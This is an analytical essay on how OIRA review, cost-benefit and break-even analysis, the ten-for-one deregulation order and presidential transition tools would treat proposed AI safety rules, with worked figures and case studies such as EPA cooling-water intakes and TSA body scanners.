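One of the EPA drafts shows why people can agree on what OIRA did and still disagree about whether it did harm. Power stations draw in large amounts of water for cooling, and the intakes kill fish and shellfish. The EPA sent OIRA a proposed rule for large existing plants, and OIRA recommended a different version. GAO gives the annual estimates for both:

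| | EPA's draft | OIRA's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $890 million | $735 million |
| Costs | $610 million | $280 million |
| Net benefits | $280 million | $455 million |

OIRA's version lowered the performance standard and let a plant propose measures suited to its own site. It also gave companies more freedom to repair environmental damage instead of meeting the standard. The electric industry had recommended the site-specific approach in its contacts with OIRA, along with other changes that OIRA did not adopt. An environmental group had asked OIRA for uniform national standards.

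The rule became less stringent, and by the government's estimates it also became better value, since it gave up $155 million in benefits to save $330 million in costs. But an analysis can easily undervalue fish that nobody catches or sells, because they have no market price, and that error would favor the looser option.

Graham headed OIRA, and Noe worked there, when the EPA wrote this rule. They cite the rule as a success because the Supreme Court upheld its cost-benefit approach in 2009.

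The same could happen to an AI rule. OIRA might accept the goal of the hospital rule imagined earlier but let hospitals choose between testing a diagnostic system before use and monitoring its errors afterward. The second option would be cheaper, but whether it would be nearly as good depends on how many patients a faulty system could harm before anyone noticed.

The power station rule may not have been typical. A 2014 analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared cost estimates in the proposed and final versions of 160 rules from 2012 and 2013. The estimates rose for 74 rules, fell for 46 and stayed the same for 40. On average they rose by $137 million, though a few rules with very large increases account for much of that. If OIRA routinely cut rules back before they became final, we would expect more estimates to fall than rise.

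This comparison is a loose test, however, because it starts with the published proposal and so misses any changes made during OIRA's first review. Public comments and new data also change the estimates between the two versions. A higher estimate may mean a stricter rule or just a more complete accounting of the same rule. And 49 of the 160 rules came from independent agencies, which OIRA did not review at the time. The results are evidence against the idea that final rules are usually much cheaper than proposals, but they can't isolate OIRA's effect.

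### Who lobbies OIRA

Critics often argue that OIRA weakens rules because it listens to industry. GAO found that outsiders had contacted OIRA about 11 of the 25 drafts that OIRA significantly affected. Regulated companies or their representatives took part in all 11 cases, and environmental or other public interest groups in three. OIRA's requests resembled what the companies had asked for in seven cases and what the public interest groups had asked for in none.

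The manganese case is the most suggestive. Steel manufacturers and a chemical company took their objections to OIRA after similar ones in their public comments had failed to persuade the EPA. The EPA then put off the manganese listing at OIRA's suggestion. But OIRA also had access to the public comments and might have reached the same view without any meeting, so the auditors could not establish that the lobbying had worked.

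In a 2011 study for the Center for Progressive Reform, Steinzor, Patoka and Goodwin found that industry representatives outnumbered those of public interest groups by about five to one at OIRA's meetings over about ten years. According to the Cato Institute, the Center also found that OIRA changed up to 84% of health and safety rules. The attendance figures are informative, but the 84% figure has the same weakness as OIRA's own totals.

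Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, avoided that weakness. They collected 1,526 final rules OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Interest groups lobbied OIRA during the final review of 126 of them, or about 8%. For 119 of the lobbied rules, Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism software to compare the draft the agency sent to OIRA with the text the agency later published, ignoring small changes in punctuation, formatting and order. The median difference was 11% and the mean 18%, with a range from 1% to 86%.

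Haeder and Yackee then tested whether more lobbying was associated with more change to a rule, controlling for the rule's length, its economic significance, the time OIRA spent on it and several other factors. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, or about 12 points for 20 additional groups. Each meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with 2.3 points more change. Meetings attended only by public interest groups had no statistically significant association with change, and they concluded that such groups did not appear to have the same influence as business.

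The figures don't quite support that contrast. The estimate for a meeting with only public interest groups was larger, at 5.0 points, but its standard error was 3.3, so the true effect could be zero or several times the effect of an industry meeting. There were probably too few of these meetings to tell. The study is decent evidence that industry lobbying is associated with change, but weak evidence that public interest lobbying is not.

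Haeder and Yackee used software to measure how much the text of rules changed. They left the question of whether the changes made the rules weaker or stronger to future research, and they acknowledged that their results show an association that may not be causal. Lobbyists may choose rules that OIRA is likely to change anyway. In *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway*, the Center for Progressive Reform nevertheless took the study as further evidence that OIRA is fundamentally deregulatory.

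The paper's two examples do show requirements getting lighter. Drug companies lobbied OIRA about a rule that would remove certain inhalers from the market because their propellants damage the ozone layer, and one group asked for a delay for an asthma drug. The final rule gave that drug an extra year. In the other case, a union of Social Security judges lobbied about a draft rule that took control of hearing schedules away from the judges and set a minimum number of cases a year. After review, the scheduling change had become a three-year pilot and the minimum was gone.

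According to Haeder and Yackee, Croley's earlier study of lobbying in the 1990s found that most rules that attracted lobbying changed during review, but it did not conclude that lobbying caused the changes. Croley also had to rely on OIRA's own record of which rules had changed.

### Is the process biased against protection?

Some critics object to the design of review as well as its results. Bagley and Revesz argued in a 2006 law review article that review is lopsided because OIRA examines what agencies do much more than what they fail to do. An agency has to defend an excessive rule at OIRA, but if it ignores a danger, it has no draft to submit, so nobody at OIRA asks it to explain.

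Livermore and Revesz later connected this to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. A captured agency often does too little, and a reviewer who looks only at new rules will miss the problem. They proposed that OIRA also examine agencies' refusals of public petitions for rules. The October 2025 memorandum has since made the process more lopsided by setting much shorter time limits for deregulation.

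DeMuth and Ginsburg, who both ran OIRA under Reagan, defended a check on new rules in 1986. They argued that agencies tend to regulate too much because each has a narrow mission and other people pay most of the cost of pursuing it. Graham and Noe make a similar point forty years later, borrowing the phrase "tunnel vision" from the judge Stephen Breyer. On this view, a review process biased against new rules corrects for agencies' tendency to overregulate.

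The disagreement therefore depends on what agencies would do without review, which the studies of OIRA can't establish. The answer probably varies by agency. An agency that relies on an industry's cooperation and expertise may regulate too little, while one charged with reducing a single hazard may regulate too much. An AI regulator could easily end up relying on industry in this way, because the companies know far more about their models than the government does.

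Another reply is that OIRA gets the blame for other people's objections. Sunstein (2013), who ran the office from 2009 to 2012, disputed the belief that OIRA's own concerns almost always cause the delay. Many of the comments an agency receives through OIRA come from other departments and White House offices. For example, OIRA returned the repair station rule because of the State Department's concerns about international treaties.

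Other departments also use OIRA review to change rules, so it is fair to correct the picture of a few economists rewriting everyone's rules. The correction matters less for stringency, because a rule softened at the Commerce Department's request is no stricter than one softened by OIRA itself.

The two sides disagree less about the cost-benefit test itself than one might expect. Revesz, a co-author of both critical articles, later ran OIRA under Biden and has urged progressives to support cost-benefit analysis. Graham and Noe, who served under George W. Bush and acknowledge that this may bias them, agree with Revesz that the method is not inherently pro- or anti-regulation. They calculate that if OIRA made a single $1 billion rule 10% better, the gain would be ten times the office's annual budget. This calculation shows how little OIRA has to achieve to justify its cost, but it doesn't measure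 what OIRA has achieved.

Sometimes OIRA pushes an agency to act. Under Graham, it began sending public "prompt letters" that suggested new rules, which earlier administrators had done only in private. In September 2001, it used one to urge the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule requiring food labels to show trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. The agency had proposed the rule in 1999 and issued it in 2003. The letter was not binding, and the agency might have finished the rule without it. Still, cost-benefit analysis tends to favor this kind of rule, because new labels cost much less than heart disease.

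OIRA has sent few prompt letters compared with the hundreds of drafts it reviews each year, and it has also looked for rules to cut. In May 2001 it asked the public which existing rules the government should rescind or change. GAO reports that 44 of the 71 nominations came from the Mercatus Center, where a former head of OIRA ran the regulatory program. OIRA gave high priority to 23 nominations, 14 of them from Mercatus. One nomination concerned a rule that would have made new air conditioners 30% more efficient, which the Energy Department replaced with a rule requiring a 20% improvement. The next year OIRA also invited proposals for stronger rules, and more than a quarter of the suggestions asked for stricter or new ones.

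### How much depends on the President?

Haeder and Yackee's *Presidentially Directed Policy Change* (2017; published in a journal in 2018) tested two explanations of how OIRA changes rules. One is that OIRA simply carries out the President's wishes. If so, a Republican White House should change rules from liberal agencies, and a Democratic one should change rules from conservative agencies. The other is that OIRA reins in agencies at both ideological extremes. The study covered about 1,500 final rules under George W. Bush and Obama, and classified agencies using expert opinions and a survey of federal executives.

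Neither idea fitted the results well. Under both Presidents, OIRA changed rules from liberal-leaning agencies such as the EPA more often and more extensively than rules from moderate or conservative ones. The Regulatory Review's *Does Presidential Ideology Influence OIRA Review?* presents this as support for the view that review is deregulatory, but Haeder and Yackee themselves wrote that the research did not provide conclusive evidence of a systematic push toward deregulation.

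Their caution seems right, because liberal-leaning agencies may write more complicated rules, or rules that affect more departments, and either would bring more changes of every kind. The finding still fits the direction of the changes the auditors saw at the EPA in 2001 and 2002. Together, the two results make it likely that review weakens environmental and safety rules more often than it strengthens them, under Presidents of both parties, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much protection is lost.

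The President and the head of OIRA still affect how hard the office presses. In their 2015 study, Haeder and Yackee found that lobbied rules changed by about six or seven percentage points less under Bush than under Obama, contrary to OIRA's reputation under the two Presidents. But GAO described the change under Graham, who headed OIRA under Bush, as a shift from "counselor" to "gatekeeper". In Graham's first eight months, OIRA returned 21 of nearly 400 drafts, more than in the previous seven years combined. In the next fifteen months, it returned only two of more than 850. Agencies may have learned what OIRA would reject and adjusted their drafts before submitting them, so the fall in returns may not mean that OIRA had lost influence.

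A President can also intervene in a single rule. In 2011 the EPA planned to tighten the national limit on ozone, the main ingredient of smog, from 75 parts per billion to 70. Business groups warned that the new limit would hurt an economy still recovering from recession. The Clean Air Act does not allow the EPA to consider cost when it sets this limit, but the law did not require a new limit that year. OIRA returned the draft in September at Obama's direction, emphasizing that the EPA was already due to reconsider the standard in 2013 using more recent science. The EPA finished that review in October 2015, still under Obama, and set the limit at 70.

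## How does a cost-benefit test treat rules against rare disasters?

A cost-benefit test can approve rules against rare disasters, but it is poorly suited to them. The costs of an AI safety rule start soon and are fairly easy to count: engineers' time, computing, and delayed product launches. The harm it prevents may be enormous and unprecedented, and nobody knows its probability. Agencies can work around the unknown probability, and at least one costly security rule has passed review that way. The ten-for-one order is a harder obstacle because its accounting includes a rule's costs but not the harm the rule prevents.

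AI rules would not be unusual if agencies did not fully quantify their costs and benefits. Graham and Noe cite a survey by Masur and Posner of 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013, which found that agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two.

### Break-even analysis

For a rule on car brakes, an agency can estimate the benefit by multiplying the crashes it expects to prevent by the average loss per crash. It can't do that for a kind of disaster that has never happened, but it can use break-even analysis. The agency works out how much the rule would have to reduce the probability of the disaster to be worth its cost, and then judges whether a reduction of that size is plausible.

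Suppose a rule that makes developers test their most capable models costs $500 million a year, and the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion. The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of the disaster by 0.05 percentage points ($500 million divided by $1 trillion), for example from 0.30% to 0.25%.

The testing rule breaks even if it lowers the annual risk of disaster by 0.05 percentage points. Whether it does depends on how likely the disaster is without the rule and how much testing helps, and both are unknown. If testing would prevent half of such disasters, the rule breaks even when the risk without it is 0.1% a year. If testing would prevent only one in twenty, the risk has to be 1% a year. Two officials could accept every figure in the analysis and still disagree about whether the rule is worth having, because they estimate these unknowns differently.

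The answer also depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss would be $10 trillion, the rule needs to cut the probability by only 0.005 points, so an agency could justify almost any rule by assuming a bigger disaster. A careful reviewer would therefore question the loss estimate as closely as the probability.

### Body scanners at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, used this method to justify body scanners. According to GAO, TSA estimated that scanners cost about $1.4 billion from 2008 to 2014. TSA calculated that the scanners would break even if they prevented one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. The calculation left out indirect losses and damage to the wider economy, which could be the largest part of the harm.

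To break even, the scanners needed about a 4% to 19% chance of preventing an attack each year, far above the 0.05 percentage points in the AI example. These figures count only attacks that the scanners prevent. If scanners stopped only one attempt in ten, attempts would have to be ten times as frequent.

TSA proposed the rule without this break-even analysis. The Mercatus Center criticized that omission in its comment, along with the lack of any benefit estimate, and said the proposal read like an attempt to justify a decision already made. TSA added the analysis to the final rule, but it is unclear whether the comments, OIRA or its own economists prompted the change.

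The scanner rule is good evidence that an agency can get a rule through review without estimating the probability of an attack, but weaker evidence that a break-even figure can win approval for something new. TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) explains that the agency had been buying scanners for years and went through rulemaking only because a court ordered it to. Rejecting the rule would have put existing airport security in doubt. OIRA could reject a rule requiring tests of AI models without affecting any equipment already in use.

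### Discounting a disaster twenty years away

Economists count a future loss as smaller than the same loss today. They divide it by one plus the discount rate, once for each year until it occurs. At a 2% discount rate, a $1 trillion loss in twenty years counts as about $673 billion today ($1 trillion / 1.02^20).

OMB sets the discount rates for regulatory analysis in Circular A-4, its guide to cost-benefit analysis. The table applies the past and present rates to the same loss and shows how much $1 billion spent today would have to reduce the probability of that loss to break even.

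| Discount rate | Status | Value today of $1 trillion in 20 years | Cut in probability needed to justify $1 billion today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Default in the 2023 circular, since withdrawn | $673 billion | 0.15 points |
| 3% | Required now, alongside 7% | $554 billion | 0.18 points |
| 7% | Required now, alongside 3% | $258 billion | 0.39 points |
| 10% | OIRA's single rate until the George H.W. Bush administration | $149 billion | 0.67 points |

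The 3% and 7% rates date from 2003. In November 2023, Biden's OMB replaced them with a single default rate of 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB also publishes other discount rates every year, but these do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB, 2026).

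An agency must now report results at both discount rates, and a rule can pass at one and fail at the other. Suppose $1 billion spent today would cut the chance of the disaster in twenty years by 0.25 percentage points. The benefit is about $1.4 billion at 3% and about $650 million at 7%. The spending is therefore worthwhile only at the lower rate, and supporters and opponents could each cite an official figure.

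The discount rate matters much less if the danger already exists. When a rule costs $500 million every year and lowers the risk in that same year, discounting shrinks the cost and the benefit equally, so the break-even risk reduction stays at 0.05 points. The rate mainly affects rules that impose costs now to protect people from much more capable systems later.

Graham and Noe report that most peer reviewers of the 2023 revision wanted more than one discount rate. They expect future versions to require several, though not necessarily 3% and 7%, and they cite research that finds 7% too high for benefits many decades away. The 2003 circular allows an agency to add a third set of results using a rate that declines over time, which an agency worried about distant AI risks would probably want to do.

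The 2003 circular, which is back in force, also gives primary emphasis to benefits for people in the United States, while the 2023 version put more weight on benefits worldwide. Agencies can still report harm to foreigners, but that harm counts for less in the main result. If half of the $1 trillion loss fell on other countries, the testing rule would have to cut the probability of that loss by twice as much to pass an analysis limited to Americans.

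### What the ten-for-one order counts

In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, Clark (2025) told agencies to add up only the costs for the ten-for-one accounts, which are separate from the cost-benefit test. If an AI testing rule spared hospitals the expense of treating injured patients, agencies that have traditionally classed such savings as benefits must keep doing so, and cannot subtract them from the rule's cost in the accounts.

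A final, significant rule enters the accounts if it has any cost. The agency then needs ten deregulatory actions whose combined savings cover that cost. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* assumes that costs last forever and converts them into one sum at a 7% discount rate, so $200 million a year becomes $2.9 billion. By the same formula, the $500 million testing rule becomes about $7.1 billion, and the $1 trillion disaster does not enter the calculation. The $7.1 billion would be somewhat lower for a rule that starts in 2027, because OIRA discounts all costs back to 2024.

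Ten actions are easier to find than $7.1 billion. Withdrawing a guidance document can count, as can formally dropping a significant proposal from before January 20, 2025, although a dropped proposal brings no savings. Agencies can also save up surplus actions and savings for later years. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions and only five regulatory ones for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. Agencies that might write AI rules finished the year in very different positions:

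| Agency | Deregulatory actions | Regulatory actions | Net savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 32 | 0 | $47.7 billion |
| Health and Human Services | 40 | 2 | $19.3 billion |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 23 | 0 | $4.2 billion |
| Transportation | 78 | 0 | $23 million |
| Commerce | 9 | 0 | $0 |
| Federal Trade Commission | 0 | 0 | $0 |

On these figures, the health department could easily have offset the hospital AI rule imagined earlier. The rule's cost of $20 million a year would be recorded as about $290 million, and the department had 20 actions left after offsetting its two new rules. The Commerce Department, if it had the legal power to issue the $500 million testing rule, would have been short by one action and $7.1 billion. It could have asked OMB's director to transfer another department's surplus. The Department of Homeland Security could have offset the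 cost of six such rules, but its 32 actions would have covered only three. The order therefore gives officials a reason to assign an AI rule to whichever department has the most to repeal, even if another department knows more about AI.

Some of the savings in the table are doubtful. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that 428 of the 646 actions were guidance documents, policy letters and internal materials. The Treasury accounted for 61% of the savings without repealing any rules, mostly by declaring old tax documents obsolete. Homeland Security's total includes the repeal of anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants, which Congress had let expire in July 2023. Those standards guarded against a rare disaster, and under this method OIRA could count their repeal as a saving without estimating how many attacks they might have prevented. But because the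 standards had already lapsed, repealing them probably changed neither the costs nor the protection.

### Exemptions and the 2026 plan

The order exempts rules on national and homeland security, but Clark's guidance limits the exemption to rules whose main direct benefit is security. For a binding rule, the guidance also requires OIRA and the agency to agree that the rule meets the "good cause" exception for skipping public comment. A binding rule against AI-assisted cyberattacks or bioweapons would therefore probably not qualify if it went through the usual comment process.

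A rule issued in an emergency, or to meet a deadline set by Congress or a court, generally still needs offsets, but they can come later. A rule with trivial costs may be exempt, but Clark's example of a trivial cost is $50,000 in total. The broadest exemption is political, because OMB's director must exempt any rule at the request of the President's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy.

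The administration plans to repeal more rules. Its 2026 regulatory plan lists 702 deregulatory actions, up from 482 in the 2025 plan, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (2026). OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) projects savings of $1.5 trillion for the fiscal year, seven times the 2025 total. By early July, agencies had finalized about $1.1 trillion of those savings, much of it through a single rulemaking, according to American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026).

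Agencies are also still issuing new rules. Dobkin (2026), in *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda*, counted 173 planned rules with an annual impact of at least $100 million, of which agencies labeled 74 deregulatory and 45 regulatory. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) reported that a renewable fuel standard had become the costliest new rule under the order, and put four new rules at a combined $41.6 billion. A later *Week in Regulation* (2026) raised the tally to 13 rules and $45.9 billion. The government as a whole could clearly absorb a $7.1 billion AI rule if the White House were willing to approve the allowance, transfer or exemption.

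### Which AI requirements would pass most easily?

Nobody has tested how different AI requirements fare under these procedures, so the following ranking is an inference from how the accounts and the cost-benefit test work.

Disclosure rules should pass a cost-benefit test most easily. If a rule only makes developers publish their safety tests, the cost is mostly staff time and would probably stay well below $100 million a year, so the agency would not need a full set of monetary estimates. It would still need ten deregulatory actions, because the order requires that many whether a rule costs $5 million or $500 million.

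The cyber incident rule proposed under CIRCIA gives an idea of what incident reporting would cost. King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024) cites the government's estimate of more than $2.6 billion through 2033 for over 200,000 reports, or about $13,000 each. An AI rule that covered only the few companies with the most capable models should cost far less. Reports of near misses would also help officials estimate probabilities, which could make it easier to justify a stricter rule later.

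CIRCIA's statutory deadline also helps, because Clark's guidance lets an agency with such a deadline publish its rule first and find offsets afterward. The agency must still count the costs that Congress imposed, because the guidance tells agencies to compare a rule with conditions before the statute.

Mandatory testing is harder to justify, and approval before release is harder still, because delay can cost more than the tests. Suppose a new model is worth $20 billion a year more to its users and developer than the model it replaces. If a regulator takes three months to approve it, the users and developer lose $5 billion. To justify that loss, the approval must cut the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.5 percentage points for that one release, ten times the yearly figure for the testing rule. A two-week review would cost about $770 million and need a cut of less than 0.08 points.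 An agency that wants approval powers would therefore have a stronger case if it proposed a short, fixed deadline for its own decisions.

Orders to halt a model that people already use look worst in a cost-benefit test, because the losses are immediate and the disaster may never come. But a rule that only gives an agency the power to issue such orders costs little until the agency uses it. If a halt would cost $10 billion and the agency expected one every fifty years, the average cost would be $200 million a year, less than half that of the testing rule. OIRA would probably want a narrow definition of when the agency may act, because this low estimate would no longer hold if halts became common. Under Clark's guidance, a costly administrative order can also count as a regulatory action in its own right. The emergency exemption would let the agency act first, but the agency would generally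 still owe ten deregulatory actions.

If this ranking is right, review favors the AI requirements that do least to prevent a disaster directly. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so they work for harms that build up gradually but are of little use if the first serious incident is the catastrophe.

### The case for the test and the case for precaution

The best argument for the test is that money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. Graham and Noe cite a 1996 study by Tengs and Graham, which found that moving existing spending on lifesaving measures to where it did the most good could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost. Regulators have limited attention and money for pandemics, power grid failures and AI accidents, and a regulator who refuses to compare these dangers may put resources where they do less good.

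Defenders also worry about the benefits a bad rule would prevent. Graham and Noe consider it urgent that the United States keep its lead in AI, and they want OIRA to press agencies harder to identify the market failure behind each rule. That pressure might help an AI safety rule, because there is a clear market failure to identify. No developer could pay for $1 trillion of damage, so developers have too little financial reason to prevent it.

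Advocates of precaution favor acting against grave and irreversible harm before anyone can estimate its probability. This argument has already come up in climate policy, where some analysts who favor strict rules object that the standard estimate of damage per ton of carbon leaves out potentially catastrophic tipping points. They prefer cost-effectiveness analysis, in which officials choose a goal and analysts look for the cheapest way to reach it. Biden's EPA calculated the climate benefits of its vehicle standards but declined to base the standards on them because the figures were too uncertain. Estimates for AI disasters would be even less certain, since climate scientists at least have long records of temperature and emissions.

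Graham and Noe reply that without a cost-benefit analysis, regulators must decide by intuition whether the goal is worth the expense. That is true, but break-even analysis also requires a judgment, here about whether the testing rule would plausibly cut the annual risk by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. Its advantage is that everyone can see the number they are judging. An opponent of the rule has to argue that the reduction would be smaller or that the loss would be less than $1 trillion.

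The two sides still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the cost-benefit test, a regulator can't issue a rule without making its benefit plausible, whereas under precaution a developer can't release a model without showing that it is safe. For recurring harms such as faulty diagnoses, the test seems the better guide, because data accumulate and officials can correct their mistakes. For an irreversible catastrophe, the case for precaution is stronger, because the government can later drop a testing rule that turns out to be unnecessary, though the rule will have caused some delay and expense.

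## How does a new administration undo its predecessor's rules?

A new administration can stop an unfinished rule in a day. Cancelling a recently finished one takes a few months and majorities in both houses of Congress, and repealing an older one usually takes more than a year. In the meantime, officials can postpone a rule, stop enforcing it or ask a court to pause a lawsuit over it. They do these things to a small minority of rules. In 2017, Trump delayed 33 (7%) of the 470 important rules agencies had issued in Obama's last year, according to Brookings' *Regulatory delay across administrations*.

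The main tools, roughly from quickest to slowest:

| Tool | What it can reach | Time it takes | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inauguration-day freeze | Drafts, and final rules not yet in the Federal Register | A day | Very little |
| Withdrawing a proposal | Any rule the agency has not finished | Days or weeks | A statute or court order that requires a rule |
| Not enforcing | Rules that depend on the agency for enforcement | None | Lawsuits by states or private parties, where the statute allows them |
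| Postponing | Final rules with effective or compliance dates still ahead | Days, or months with public comment | A court |
| Congressional Review Act | Rules from about the last five months of the old term, and some older actions | The first few months of the new term | Either house of Congress, or a veto |
| Pausing a lawsuit | Rules under challenge in court | Weeks to obtain, and it can last for years | The judges |
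| Full repeal | Any rule | At least a year, often two or three | A court that finds the reasons inadequate |

### Rules that are not finished

On inauguration day, the White House sends agencies a memorandum telling them to hold their pending rules. Every President who took over from the other party between 1981 and 2021 did this. The freeze usually covers even signed final rules that the Federal Register has not yet published. In *Regulation in Transition*, Davis Noll and Revesz (2019) judged the freeze effective against proposals but narrow, because it reaches only a small fraction of what the previous administration produced.

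Withdrawing a proposal is easy because it does not yet bind anybody. But if a statute or court order requires a rule, the agency can drop its draft and must still issue one. If the hospital AI rule imagined earlier were under review at OIRA on January 20, and no statute required it, the new administration could end several years of work without having to give much of a reason.

### Finished rules that companies do not yet follow

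A final rule remains law until it is removed, but the agency can decline to enforce it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs that states used for lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. Courts may still review the decision if a statute sets guidelines for how the agency uses its enforcement powers, or if the agency abandons its duties altogether.

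Companies still have a reason to comply, because the next administration can start enforcing again. The general time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, which is longer than a presidential term. This threat is weaker for rules whose violations are hard to detect. A later administration could easily tell that a developer had never published a required safety test, but it might never learn of an incident that a developer failed to report.

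Postponement is more formal. The agency publishes a notice that delays the rule's effective date or compliance deadline. This buys time and makes a later repeal easier to defend. Once a factory has bought equipment to meet a rule, repeal gives up the rule's benefits without recovering the money. If the agency postpones the rule before anyone buys the equipment, it can count that cost as a saving from repeal. Davis Noll and Revesz give the example of the EPA's 2017 rule on chemical accidents. The agency suspended the rule, then proposed in 2018 to rescind most of it and counted the full cost of compliance as a saving.

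A court threw out that suspension, and in December 2018 the EPA acknowledged that the rule was in force. By then, companies had gained well over a year of delay. Courts have generally not let agencies suspend finished rules without public comment, and they struck down many of the first Trump administration's suspensions. Davis Noll and Revesz still considered suspensions a success for the administration, because an agency can often replace the rule or withdraw the delay before a court decides.

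Money already spent on compliance would protect an AI testing rule from repeal less than it protects most rules. Most of the testing rule's costs recur with every model, so repeal would still save developers a good deal after years of compliance.

### Cancellation by Congress

Under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), an agency must send each new rule to Congress before the rule can take effect. Congress then has about 60 working days to pass a resolution of disapproval. The resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, not the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. If the President signs the resolution, the rule is void and any rule it replaced comes back.

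The Act is nearly useless for most of a President's term because the President must sign each resolution, and few Presidents will cancel their own agencies' rules. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) counts 17 vetoes up to the end of that year: five by Obama, one by Trump and 11 by Biden. In June 2026, as Davidson reported in *Senate upholds Trump's mercury rule repeal* (2026), Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, tried to use the Act to overturn the repeal of limits on mercury pollution. The Senate rejected the resolution, and Trump could have vetoed it if Congress had passed it.

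The Congressional Review Act becomes powerful when the presidency changes hands because of its look-back provision. If an agency submits a rule during the last 60 legislative days of a session, the next Congress gets a new period to cancel it. Legislative days are days on which Congress meets, so the cutoff date varies. In the most recent change of President, it was August 16, 2024, about five months before Biden left office. To cancel rules this way, the new President's party also needs to control both houses, as it did in 2001, 2017, 2021 and 2025.

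| Period | Rules cancelled |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 |
| 2017–18 | 16 |
| 2021 | 3 |
| 2025 | 22 |

The one rule cancelled in 2001 was a Labor Department rule on workplace strain injuries, issued in November 2000 while the presidential election was still in dispute. The 16 cancellations of 2017–18 include 14 late Obama rules and two actions by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Democrats first used the Act in 2021, and one of their three targets was a Trump rule that had loosened limits on methane. Cancellation can therefore also restore a stricter rule, but the Act suits Republicans better because Congress can use it only to delete rules, not to write new ones.

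Unlike an ordinary repeal, cancellation also bars the agency from ever issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorizes it. The exact scope of that phrase is unsettled. *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, in The Regulatory Review, mentions a recent decision by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that reads it narrowly. If Congress cancelled a rule requiring AI developers to test models before release, a later administration could probably still require incident reports, or even different tests, under a narrow reading. A broad reading might prevent it from issuing any rule on the subject.

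A late rule can therefore be worse for its supporters than no rule. Of the 22 actions that Congress cancelled in 2025, 13 were ordinary look-back cases. In five of these, advocacy groups had sued to force an agency to issue the rule and had won a deadline that fell inside the look-back period. Congress cancelled the resulting rules, and the agencies now can't issue similar ones.

The other nine cancellations in 2025 extended the Act beyond its usual use. Three concerned permissions for California to set its own vehicle emission standards. GAO and the Senate's adviser on procedure had concluded that these were not rules, but the Senate went ahead anyway. For the remaining six, Congress asked GAO whether old plans for managing public land counted as rules. GAO said they did, and because the government had never submitted the plans to Congress, the time limit for cancelling them began only with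 GAO's answer. The oldest plan dated from 2022. Brugger (2026) reported in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* that the effort to widen the Act showed no sign of slowing.

This matters for AI because agencies often act through guidance, which they may never submit to Congress. Congress had already used the same method in 2018 to cancel guidance that the consumer finance bureau issued in 2013. If an agency publishes a statement on AI testing without submitting it, Congress could remain able to cancel it indefinitely. Courts may narrow the method. In September 2026, a federal judge ruled against the EPA's attempt to let Congress cancel California's permissions, according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves*.

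### Asking the courts to help

Companies or states challenge many important rules in court, and a case can take two years. If the presidency changes hands during the case, the new administration is left defending a rule it dislikes. It can ask the judges for an abeyance, which pauses the case while the administration reconsiders the rule.

A pause in litigation can stop a rule from ever taking effect, as it did with the Clean Power Plan, Obama's limit on carbon dioxide from power stations. The Supreme Court had blocked the plan until the litigation ended. In 2017 the lower court had heard the arguments and could have ruled at any time, but it granted the Trump administration's request to wait. The litigation stayed open, so the block stayed in place. Even where a rule is in force, a pause prevents the court from upholding it, which would make repeal harder to justify. Davis Noll and Revesz,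 in *Presidential Transitions*, found that Biden's lawyers asked for pauses in many more cases that had already reached argument than Trump's had.

An administration can also avoid the repeal procedure by telling the court that the rule is unlawful and asking the judges to strike it down. Biden's lawyers did this successfully in several cases where nobody else had joined the lawsuit to defend a Trump rule. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), another appeals court, struck down a Biden rule on airline fees. The Transportation Department agreed to that outcome, but the judges ruled as they did because the department had relied on a study without giving the public a proper chance to comment on it.

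A new administration can ask a court to strike down its predecessor's rule, but judges can refuse. Trump's EPA asked the appeals court in Washington to invalidate a 2024 limit on soot, arguing that the agency's previous leaders had exceeded their powers and ignored costs. A three-judge panel unanimously rejected the request, as Daly reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026). If an administration made the same request about an AI safety rule, much would depend on whether a state or an advocacy group had joined the case early enough to defend the rule.

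### Full repeal and the duty to explain

An agency can repeal any of its rules, however old, through notice and comment. Government Executive (2026) reports that this usually takes a year or more, and Davis Noll and Revesz estimate that a major rulemaking takes two to three years. An agency can manage only a few such projects at once. It must also convince a court that the change isn't arbitrary and capricious, a test that the Supreme Court developed largely in three cases.

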